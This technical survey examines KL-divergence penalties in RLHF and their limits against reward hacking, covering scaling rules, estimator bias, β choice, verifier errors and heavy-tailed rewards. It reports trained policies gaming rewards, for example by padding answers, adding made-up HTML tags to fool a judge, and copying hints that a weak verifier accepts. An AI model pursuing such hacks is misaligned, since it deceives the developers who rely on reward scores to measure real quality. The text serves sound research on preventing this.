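Gao and colleagues' RL formula also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$, the shape found for best-of-$n$, fitted about as well. The results therefore confirm a peak but don't show which of the two formulas is right. Like a gold reward model, GPT-4 is a stand-in for people, though a different kind.

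Unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments, policy size made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference and its performance began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model's performance declined less, and hardly at all with IPO. The results are compatible because in a direct method the policy also serves as the reward model, and larger reward models are more robust.

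Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that comparisons don't fully determine the policy. Suppose a dataset contains two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, and one labeller prefers the first while another prefers the second. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives the two responses equal probability, whatever that probability is. A policy that gives each of them 50% therefore has the same loss as one that gives each almost zero and puts the rest on a third response that nobody compared.

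### How much divergence a given amount of data supports

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help, but they did not find a simple rule for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Its model has a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. When $p$ is high, prompts share many candidate answers, so a comparison made for one prompt is often useful for another.

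Developers choose $M$ pairs of responses without knowing the rewards or the prompts to come, and labellers compare them. A policy may then use the results in any way it likes, provided that it stays within $K$ nats of a reference that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Either the budget or the data sets the limit, whichever is smaller. The proof handles each in turn.

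1. *The budget.* Under the reference, the reward of the chosen response has normal tails with scale $\sigma$. The argument at the start of this section then limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.
2. *The data.* The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The data reveal nothing about any other response, so its expected reward is just $\mu$. On average at most $2pM$ of the compared responses are candidates for a new prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these, or fall back on an average response. Let $Z$ be the gain from doing so. Then $\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]\le(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every positive $t$, because the exponential of the largest gain is at most the sum of the exponentials of all of them. Taking logarithms and choosing the best $t$, exactly as before but with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

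Suppose $p=0.01$. With 100,000 comparisons, $\log(1+2pM)$ is 7.6, so divergence beyond 7.6 nats cannot raise the limit on the gain above $3.9\sigma$. With a million comparisons, the useful budget rises to 9.9 nats and the limit to $4.5\sigma$. Nobody knows $p$ for a real language model, so we can use the formula only to estimate how the budget changes with the amount of data. This works because $p$ hardly affects the difference between the budgets for two values of $M$. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the budget by about $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats.

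Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to the limit. They select about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which yields a ranking of all of them, and the policy then picks the highest-ranked candidates that its budget allows. For large $M$ and $K$ the gain is at least about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}.$$

Here ten times the data adds only 1.15 nats, because the number of ranked responses grows with the square root of $M$. The paper describes the two results as within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of each other, but when $p$ is small this holds only for very large $M$. With $p=0.01$ and 100,000 comparisons, the upper limit corresponds to 7.6 nats and the construction to 1.5.

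The theory explains why true reward stops rising but not why it then falls. In the construction, the proxy reward of a response is its expected true reward given all the comparisons. Raising the average of this proxy always raises the average true reward by the same amount, so overoptimisation cannot occur. A real reward model lacks this property, so going beyond the budget that its data support can lower true reward as well as fail to raise it.

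### Testing the rule

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so larger datasets had more prompts. To evaluate each proxy, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and optimised against the proxy in two ways. The first was best-of-$n$, which reaches a KL divergence of about 8 nats at most. The second reweighted the responses by $e^{r/\beta}$ to approximate the best policy for the penalised objective. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score at any strength of optimisation.

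If the data were the limiting factor, this peak should rise with $\sqrt{\log M}$, and it did so closely. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak under best-of-$n$, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit explained at least 94.7% in all ten settings, including those with larger proxies and those with random errors in about a third of the labels. Over this range, the peak clearly does not grow linearly with $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$.

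The evidence for the exact form is weaker. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation in the first setting and fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the smallest proxy had noisy labels. With error-free labels and the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better. The two forms are hard to tell apart because $\log M$ only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, from 6.4 to 12.6.

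Aouad and colleagues also tested the height of the peak but not the divergence at which it occurs, so the advice about budgets rests on the theory and its successful prediction of the height. They used no human labels and trained no policy with reinforcement learning, and they leave both to future work. The lack of RL experiments matters because RL also increases the divergence through changes that affect neither reward. An extra 2.3 nats for an ideal policy might correspond to many more in a PPO run, and nobody has measured how many.

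If the rule does carry over, collecting more data of the same kind increases the KL budget only slowly. Suppose a developer's comparisons support a budget of 8 nats. Ten times as many would support about 10.3 nats and raise the limit on the gain by 13%. Doubling the limit would take 32 nats, which would require about 26 billion times the original number of comparisons.

The theorem assumes, however, that developers choose the pairs in advance. In practice they can collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model as the policy improves, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the RL formula gives

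$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k),$$

which is $b\,d\log k$ more than a single round gives. With the made-up coefficients used above, four rounds would raise the gold score at 20 nats from 1.8 to 4.3. That is probably too optimistic, because very short rounds fall in the region near the start where the formula fails. Gao and colleagues expect the benefit to stop growing beyond some number of rounds, and they did not test how many.

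## How the penalty is set and computed, and whether it does more than stopping early

Developers usually control the KL divergence indirectly, by choosing $\beta$ and having the training program estimate the divergence from the policy's responses. Some common ways of estimating it make the penalty weaker than intended or reverse it. There is also evidence that a correctly computed penalty achieves little beyond what stopping training early would.

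### Adding up the tokens

The divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the log ratios of its tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right].$$

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{120}$ responses of 24 tokens. The program therefore estimates it from sampled responses by adding up the log ratios of the tokens in each one. If a three-token response has log ratios of 0.3, −0.1 and 1.2, the estimate is 1.4 nats, and at $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 0.14.

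This estimate is right on average but, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out, notoriously noisy. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that became a standard reference, discussed less noisy alternatives. With $\rho=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a sampled token, the three estimators in common use are

$$k_1=\log\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\log\rho+\frac1\rho-1.$$

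The estimator $k_1$ is the log ratio. The estimator $k_2$ is never negative, but its average differs from the KL divergence. The estimator $k_3$ is also never negative, and it adds to $k_1$ a term that averages zero over the policy's own samples, so it has the same average as $k_1$.

In the earlier two-response example, the reference gave A and B equal probability and the policy gave A 90%, so the divergence was 0.368 nats.

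| Estimator | Value if A is sampled | Value if B is sampled | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.368 | 0.66 |
| $k_2$ | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.285 | 0.34 |
| $k_3$ | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.368 | 0.67 |

At this distance from the reference, the standard deviation of $k_3$ is no smaller than that of $k_1$. If the policy had moved only to a 55% probability of A, the standard deviation of $k_3$ would be about 150 times smaller than that of $k_1$, and the bias of $k_2$ would be negligible.

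### In the reward or in the loss

PPO-style RLHF subtracts the KL estimate from the reward, so the algorithm treats the estimate as a fixed number attached to a response. GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards, popularized putting the KL term directly in the objective, where the algorithm differentiates the estimate with respect to the policy's weights. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives GRPO's full objective.

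Putting the KL estimate in the reward gives a different gradient from putting it in the loss. A change in the policy's weights alters the average divergence by changing how often the policy produces each response and by changing each response's log ratio. The gradient accounts for only the first effect when the estimate is in the reward, and only the second when it is in the loss.

The example is small enough to calculate both. The policy's only parameter is the log odds of A. The true gradient of the divergence is 0.198, and a positive gradient means the penalty moves the policy back towards 50/50.

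| Estimator | Gradient if in the reward | Gradient if in the loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.198 | 0 | 0.198 |
| $k_2$ | −0.101 | 0.198 | 0.097 |
| $k_3$ | −0.202 | 0.400 | 0.198 |

With $k_1$ in the reward, A gets a penalty of 0.59 and B gets a bonus of 1.61, so training correctly makes B more common again. With $k_3$ in the reward, both responses get a penalty, but B's is much larger, so the penalty makes B even rarer and moves the policy further from the reference.

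In the loss, $k_1$ has no effect on average. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) proves this in general, and also proves that $k_2$ gives the right gradient even though it is a biased estimate of the divergence. The paper also shows that $k_3$ in the loss, the usual GRPO choice, gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which here is twice as strong as the correct gradient.

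The reversed divergence leads to a different best policy,

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is a number larger than every score, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. This can matter a great deal for reward hacking. In the earlier example with a gibberish exploit that scored 10, the normal penalty at $\beta=1$ held the exploit to 0.7% of responses. With the reversed divergence, $\lambda$ must exceed 10, so the ordinary answer gets at most $0.9/9$, or 10%, and the better answer at most $0.1/8$, or 1.25%. The exploit takes the remaining 89%.

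That calculation treats each response as a single token. For longer responses, the $k_3$ loss applies the reversed divergence at each token, given the text the policy has already written, and Tang and Munos note that the result is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. Another fault of token-level losses is that the gradient for each token leaves out the penalties on later tokens, even though an odd opening word can lead the policy into a passage that is improbable under the reference.

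When the policy is close to the reference, the choice of divergence hardly matters. At a 55% probability of A, the correct gradient is 0.0497 and the $k_3$ loss gives 0.0500. Tang and Munos likewise found that the two produced similar rewards at each divergence when they trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. But the $k_3$ loss made little progress when they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion by minimising the divergence between them, which started out large. Overoptimisation happens at larger divergences, so good results from a lightly trained policy are weak evidence that the $k_3$ loss will work there.

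### What the errors cost in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. Putting $k_3$ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$, as the wrong sign in the example suggests. Putting $k_1$ in the loss should add noise but no penalty, and several of these runs became unstable.

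The other two combinations trained stably, and $k_1$ in the reward gave better models than $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta=0.05$, the relative gain in accuracy for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions, which were outside its training. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that nearly every GRPO implementation uses the biased version. It recommends putting the penalty in the reward, partly because of a large advantage outside the training domain. Shah and colleagues' results support the recommendation, but the advantage on science was large for only one of their two main models.

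Accuracy in these runs also fell as $\beta$ rose, so some of the advantage of $k_1$ might come from restraining the policy less at the same nominal $\beta$. The rewards came from checking answers, which leaves little room for reward hacking. No comparable experiment has yet shown how much the biased gradient matters with a learned reward model.

A simple correction exists. Large training runs often learn from responses that a slightly older version of the policy wrote, and PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a page of software documentation, warns that $k_3$ is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy itself. The correction multiplies each token's estimate by the ratio

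$$w=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version that wrote the response. Shah and colleagues credit this weighting to Zhang and colleagues (2025). The Chinese developer DeepSeek adopted it for its V3.2 model and described it in that model's technical report later the same year.

The ratio $w$ corrects for older samples, but it also corrects the gradient when there are no older samples. In that case $w$ equals 1 but still changes with the policy's weights, so differentiating it adds the part of the gradient that the loss had left out. In the table above, that part is −0.202, which brings the gradient from 0.400 to the correct 0.198.

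DeepSeek was concerned about tokens that have become much rarer under the policy than under the reference. The $k_3$ loss raises such a token's log probability with a weight of $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, which has no upper limit. For a token with a probability of 0.1 under the reference and 0.0001 under the policy, the weight is 1,000. After the correction, the weight is the size of the log ratio, which is 6.9 for this token. The corrected gradient is still computed token by token, so it misses the effect of early tokens on later ones. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another fix, in which the loss has the value of $k_3$ but the gradient of $k_2$. That gradient is unbiased only when the responses are sampled from the current policy.

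### Choosing β

Many developers fix $\beta$ for the whole run. InstructGPT used 0.02, and DeepSeekMath, the 2024 model that introduced GRPO, used 0.04. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used only 0.001. Their policies usually stayed within 100 nats of the reference, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1 points of reward, and the researchers suspected it might be unnecessary.

These values are hard to compare because reward models use different scales. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so its $\beta$ weights the KL penalty against reward measured in those standard deviations.

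Ziegler and colleagues avoided this problem in some of their 2019 experiments by choosing a target divergence and letting the program adjust $\beta$. After each batch, it computes the relative error

$$e=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{measured}}-K_{\text{target}}}{K_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)$$

and updates the coefficient:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\beta\,(1+0.1\,e).$$

Suppose the target KL is 10 nats, the KL measured on a batch is 15 nats and $\beta$ is 0.1. The relative error is 0.5, which clipping reduces to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2% to 0.102. If the KL on the next batch is 9 nats, the error is −0.1 and $\beta$ falls by 1%. Clipping keeps one noisy batch from changing $\beta$ by more than 2%, but 35 batches in a row at the upper limit would double it.

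A target in nats keeps its meaning when the reward model's scale changes, and Ziegler and colleagues could compare runs at the same divergence.

### A price and a limit

A penalty and a hard KL limit lead to the same best policies. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy at some $\beta$, and let $K$ be its divergence. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\beta K.$$

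If $\pi$ has a divergence of at most $K$, its average proxy reward cannot exceed that of $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is also the best policy under a limit of $K$ nats. Raising that limit slightly would increase the highest achievable average proxy reward by about $\beta$ per nat.

For normally distributed scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, the earlier formula gives $K=\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so halving $\beta$ should quadruple the divergence. Stiennon and colleagues measured a divergence of 3.8 nats for their summarisation policy at $\beta=0.10$. From that value, the formula predicts 7.8 nats at $\beta=0.07$ and 15 at $\beta=0.05$, fairly close to the measured 9.4 and 19.

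A fixed $\beta$ and a fixed limit on divergence respond differently to unexpected changes. If the scale of the scores doubles, a fixed $\beta$ allows four times the divergence, while a fixed limit allows no more than before. The increase is larger in the example with the gibberish exploit, where lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the best policy's divergence from 0.13 nats to 13.4 because the exploit's extra reward now outweighs the penalty. A limit of 1 nat would have kept the exploit to a small share of responses. Developers who use a fixed $\beta$ therefore have good reason to monitor the divergence as well.

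### Gao and colleagues' doubt

Stopping training early is an even simpler way to limit divergence, and in an idealised case it gives exactly the same policy as the penalty. Suppose each training step, with no penalty, multiplies every response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales. After $t$ steps, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta t r}$, which is also the best policy for a penalty with $\beta=1/(\eta t)$. With $\eta=0.1$, stopping after 20 steps gives the same policy as training to convergence with $\beta=0.5$.

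Real training adjusts shared weights from a limited number of samples, so it need not follow this path. Gao and colleagues tested this with their gold reward model by using PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, with several values of $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ made the gold score level off earlier, but didn't measurably raise it at any given divergence from the starting policy. They described the effect as "akin to early stopping".

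The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it widened the gap between them. A high proxy reward comes partly from the reward model's errors, and in these runs the extra proxy reward was all error, as far as the gold model could measure. A developer who used the penalty would have had an equally good policy and a more misleading score, which is why Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other RL experiments.

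Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they had mostly used PPO's default settings. Even in their runs without an explicit penalty, PPO's own limit on each update slowed the policy's drift from the reference. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

### What stopping early cannot do

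Even if the penalty never improved the best achievable true reward, it would make that reward easier to reach. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, stopping twice as late would give a policy with about four times the KL divergence from the reference. With a large enough penalty, the divergence settled at a stable value. The developer still has to choose $\beta$ without knowing which value is best, but once a run settles, there is time to collect human judgments, and a few hundred extra steps do little harm.

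A penalty's strength can also vary by domain within a run, whereas a single stopping time applies to every domain. DeepSeek reported for V3.2 that different domains benefit from different strengths, and that mathematics may do best with a weak penalty or none.

Some runs become unstable before they have learned much, and stopping them early gives up whatever they might still have gained. Shah and colleagues saw this instability when they trained on responses from much older versions of the policy, a common way to save time in large runs. On an arithmetic puzzle with checkable answers, training was unstable without a penalty, but a $\beta$ of only 0.005 kept it stable as long as they used $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss.

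### Later tests

In Tang and Munos's mathematics runs, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger $\beta$ gave more reward at the same divergence. But this reward came from matching the correct answer, so the gain on the training problems was real. The penalty can evidently reduce divergence that adds no reward, and whether this improves true reward depends on what the training reward measures.

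Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared training with and without a KL penalty while testing their own method for limiting reward hacking. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. One came from a rule that checked the answer and its format. The other was a score from 1 to 5 given by a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which could see the correct answer but was still easy to fool.

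| Reward | Policy size | Accuracy before RL | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The penalty lowered accuracy when the reward was reliable, but it kept the larger policy from collapsing when the reward was unreliable. With the smaller policy and the language-model judge, the difference between training with and without the penalty was about as large as the variation between runs. In that setting, the unpenalised policy learned to add extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised its score while its accuracy fell. Its accuracy had peaked early in the run, so stopping then would have avoided much of the decline.

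Ackermann and colleagues addressed the early-stopping question more directly in another experiment, which used general instructions and a reward model trained on preferences from GPT-4.1-Nano. GPT-4.1-Nano also judged the results against reference answers. The researchers stopped every run early, with or without a penalty, based on its win rate during training.

| Policy size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty |
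|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The penalty added between 4 and 9 percentage points, whereas the last two columns should be about equal if it were only a form of early stopping. Some of this gain may come from selection, because Ackermann and colleagues tried several penalty strengths for each model size and reported the best. The policies were also small, and no people judged the responses. Still, the gain appeared at all three sizes, and RL without a penalty did not improve the smallest policy.

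The two studies may disagree because their algorithms differ. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, where PPO's clipping has no effect, so their unpenalised runs lacked the indirect restraint that clipping provided in Gao and colleagues' runs. An explicit penalty would then make a larger difference. Testing this would require varying both $\beta$ and the number of updates per batch in the same experiment, and comparing true reward at equal divergence.

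## When staying close to the reference does not prevent reward hacking

Keeping the policy close to the reference, by any method, protects only against reward model errors that the policy can exploit only by moving far from it. Some hacks require little movement because the reference already produces them. Others score so highly that a policy can earn most of its reward from them while almost never producing them, which leaves the KL divergence near zero. In tasks with many steps, small changes to each choice can also add up to an outcome that the reference would almost never reach.

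### Hacks that the reference already produces

If a behaviour appears in 1% of the reference's responses, a policy can produce it in every response at a KL divergence of only $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. That is well within the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for a short continuation. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 0.46, so if the behaviour is a hack that adds half a point of proxy reward, the policy still gains by using it in every response.

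*GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in diffusion models, points out that if a hack and a better response are equally probable under the reference, the proxy reward alone determines which one the policy favors at every $\beta$.

Making answers longer is a hack of this kind that incurs only a small KL penalty. Suppose the reference stops with probability 1/4 after each sentence, so its answers average four sentences, and training lowers this probability to 1/12, so they average twelve. If nothing else changes, the divergence is about 1.1 nats for the whole answer. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for tripling the average length is about 0.11 points of reward, compared with about 18 for the 24 tokens of gibberish in the earlier example.

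*ODIN* (2024) tested how well a larger $\beta$ controls length. The reference was Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and the reward model was trained on about 22,000 examples from a public dataset of human preferences. The reward model was strongly biased toward longer answers: it agreed with people 86.8% of the time when they had chosen the longer answer, but only 39.3% when they had chosen the shorter one. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers with the reference's, and the win score was 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

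In the PPO runs, $\beta$ ranged from 0.0025 to 0.02. A larger $\beta$ limited the growth in length, but it also kept the policy closer to the reference and lowered the win score. Some of the lost score may reflect GPT-4's bias toward long answers, so the paper compares methods at equal average length. When training also capped the reward model's scores, changing $\beta$ made little difference.

Correcting the reward model worked better. *ODIN* gives the reward model two outputs, trains one to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and discards the length output before RL. This reduced the correlation between reward and length to about zero, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At equal length, the resulting policies beat those from heavily tuned PPO, according to GPT-4 and a small group of college students. However, when people had chosen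 the shorter answer, the corrected reward model agreed with them only 45.4% of the time.

More recent evidence also suggests that a larger $\beta$ may not stop hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with $\beta$ set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, against a judge built from Qwen3-14B that gave scores without reasoning first. All five policies hacked this judge to a similar degree, according to scores from gpt-oss-120b, a larger model used as the gold standard. Hacks that require little KL divergence from the reference would explain this result, but the experiment did not measure how common the hacks were under the reference, and a coefficient above 0.1 might have had more effect.

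### Wrong answers that a verifier accepts

When a reward has only two values, the KL penalty does not change the ratio of hacks to correct answers. Many developers use such a reward to train models on mathematics or code, with a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose that 20% of the reference's answers are correct, 5% are wrong but pass the check, and the verifier rejects the other 75%. All accepted answers have the same score, so the best policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference does. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy gives correct answers 80% of the time and hacks 20% of the time. Hacks are then four times as common as in the reference, at a divergence of only 1.39 nats. A larger $\beta$ would limit the rise in hacks, but it would limit the rise in correct answers by the same factor.

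Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove how little protection the penalty guarantees in this setting. If a policy has a KL divergence of $K$ nats from the reference, its probability of hacking differs from the reference's by at most

$$\sqrt{K/2}.$$

This is the earlier $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ limit, applied to a quantity that equals 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise, so $\sigma=1/2$. To guarantee that the hacking rate rises by no more than 10 percentage points, developers would have to keep the divergence at or below 0.02 nats. At 2 nats, the limit is 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing.

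The penalty also limits decreases in hacking as much as increases, because it restricts how far the policy moves but not whether it moves towards correct answers or hacks. Moya and colleagues show that this problem is general by swapping the labels on the answers the verifier accepts, so that correct answers count as hacks and hacks count as correct. The verifier's scores and the penalty stay the same, so training follows the same path. Any change that reduces hacking under the original labels therefore reduces correct answers under the swapped ones. This means no method that uses only the verifier, the policy and the reference can guarantee less hacking without any loss of correct answers.

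The proof shows that no guarantee can cover every possible labelling, but the KL penalty may still succeed on a particular task. Developers often know enough to rule out the swapped labels. The usual argument for the KL penalty depends on such knowledge, because it assumes that the reference policy seldom hacks.

An experiment with a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, shows how far hacking can spread when that assumption is false. The model had to replace a string of digits by given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying it was a hack. Before RL, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers that the verifier rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

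If the policy started with the proportions in its training mixture, that change requires a divergence of only about 1.1 nats, so a KL budget of 2 nats would have allowed it. New information about correctness did prevent it. When the researchers checked the accepted answers and used the results to correct each update, 97.2% of the final answers were right. When they checked only a random quarter of the accepted answers, the figure was 95.2%.

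In principle, the best policy keeps the reference's ratio of hacks to correct answers, but in practice training can change that ratio in either direction. Moya and colleagues give an example with one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer. The more common of the two accepted answers contributes more to the gradient, so its lead over the other grows. A KL penalty would oppose this, which helps when the hack is more common but hurts when the correct answer is.

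*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found a case in which the penalty hurt. Training had pushed the share of hacks among accepted answers below the base model's level, but raising $\beta$ to 0.3 brought it back up to that level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. More generally, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that if both the reference and the proxy reward are poor, a strong penalty keeps the policy near poor behaviour, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy.

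### Rare responses with enormous scores

Even a hack that the reference almost never produces can be cheap if its score is high enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this depends on the tail of the score distribution, meaning how quickly extreme scores become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if, for every $a>0$,

$$e^{at}\,P(\text{score}>t)\to\infty\quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

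so that extreme scores become rare more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while power laws are heavy-tailed.

If the reference's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, another distribution can have an average score as high as we like and a KL divergence from the reference as close to zero as we like (Theorem 1 of the paper). We can construct such a distribution by moving a small share of the probability above a high threshold $t$, then raising $t$.

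Suppose a response from the reference scores above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, for every $t \ge 1$. The average score is then 1.5, and scores above $t$ average $1.5t$.

| Probability moved | To scores above | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 150 | 0.0031 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000,000 | 1,500 | 0.00005 |

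The divergence is roughly the share of probability moved multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which those scores become more common. The gain grows in proportion to $t$, but the logarithm grows only with $\log t$, so moving a smaller share to a higher score can give a larger gain with less divergence. With normally distributed scores, however, moving 1% of the probability more than 1,000 standard deviations above the mean would raise the average by 10 standard deviations and produce a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

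Under Theorem 2, if a quantity has light tails, a bounded divergence allows only a bounded change in its average, and the change shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For sub-Gaussian quantities, the change is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result from distributions of scores to language models. Adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, and the reward depends only on the finished response. We can therefore multiply the probability of every response whose reward is above the threshold by the same factor, and the resulting distribution defines next-token probabilities, which are a policy.

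Suppose the true reward is light-tailed but the reward model's errors make the proxy heavy-tailed. Some policies then have an enormous proxy reward and almost no divergence from the reference, and by Theorem 2 their true reward is almost the same as the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The theorem shows that optimisation can fail to improve the true reward, but it doesn't show that responses get worse. If the true reward instead has a heavy lower tail, a tiny divergence can lower it a great deal.

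No choice of $\beta$ prevents this, because the penalised objective has no maximum. The usual formula for the best policy also fails, because its normalising sum $Z$ is infinite. These policies would also be hard to detect. In the second row of the table, one extra response in 10,000 is a hack, so a sample of 1,000 responses would contain one only about 10% of the time, and the measured divergence would look too small to raise concern.

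Training might never find such a policy, since it may never sample a response that appears once in $10^{15}$ draws. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that the reward and the divergence will more likely grow large together, which could still raise true reward. They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed KL budget. Their informal argument uses a toy model in which a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, the frequency of its hacks and the severity of each hack. In this model, once the hacks are severe enough, the policy gains more by giving up quality and using the KL budget for hacks.

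A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with a bounded reward has no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

### Why light tails are not enough

Theorem 4 shows that the best policy's true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ falls to zero if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit. The result needs independence, although Kwa and colleagues mention it in their discussion and not in the theorem itself.

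The reason is easy to see from the formula for the best policy. With $r=r^*+e$,

$$e^{r/\beta}=e^{r^*/\beta}\,e^{e/\beta}.$$

If $r^*$ and $e$ are independent under the reference, the two factors reweight them separately. As long as $Z$ is finite, the true reward then has the same distribution as it would with a perfect reward model at the same $\beta$. The error only increases the divergence and inflates the proxy reward.

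Two further theorems replace the KL penalty with a threshold, keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds $t$. Both assume that the error is independent of the true reward. If the error's tail is heavy enough and much heavier than that of the true reward, the average true reward approaches the reference model's average as $t$ increases, because a very high proxy reward is then almost always due to an extreme error (Theorem 5). If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as $t$ increases (Theorem 6).

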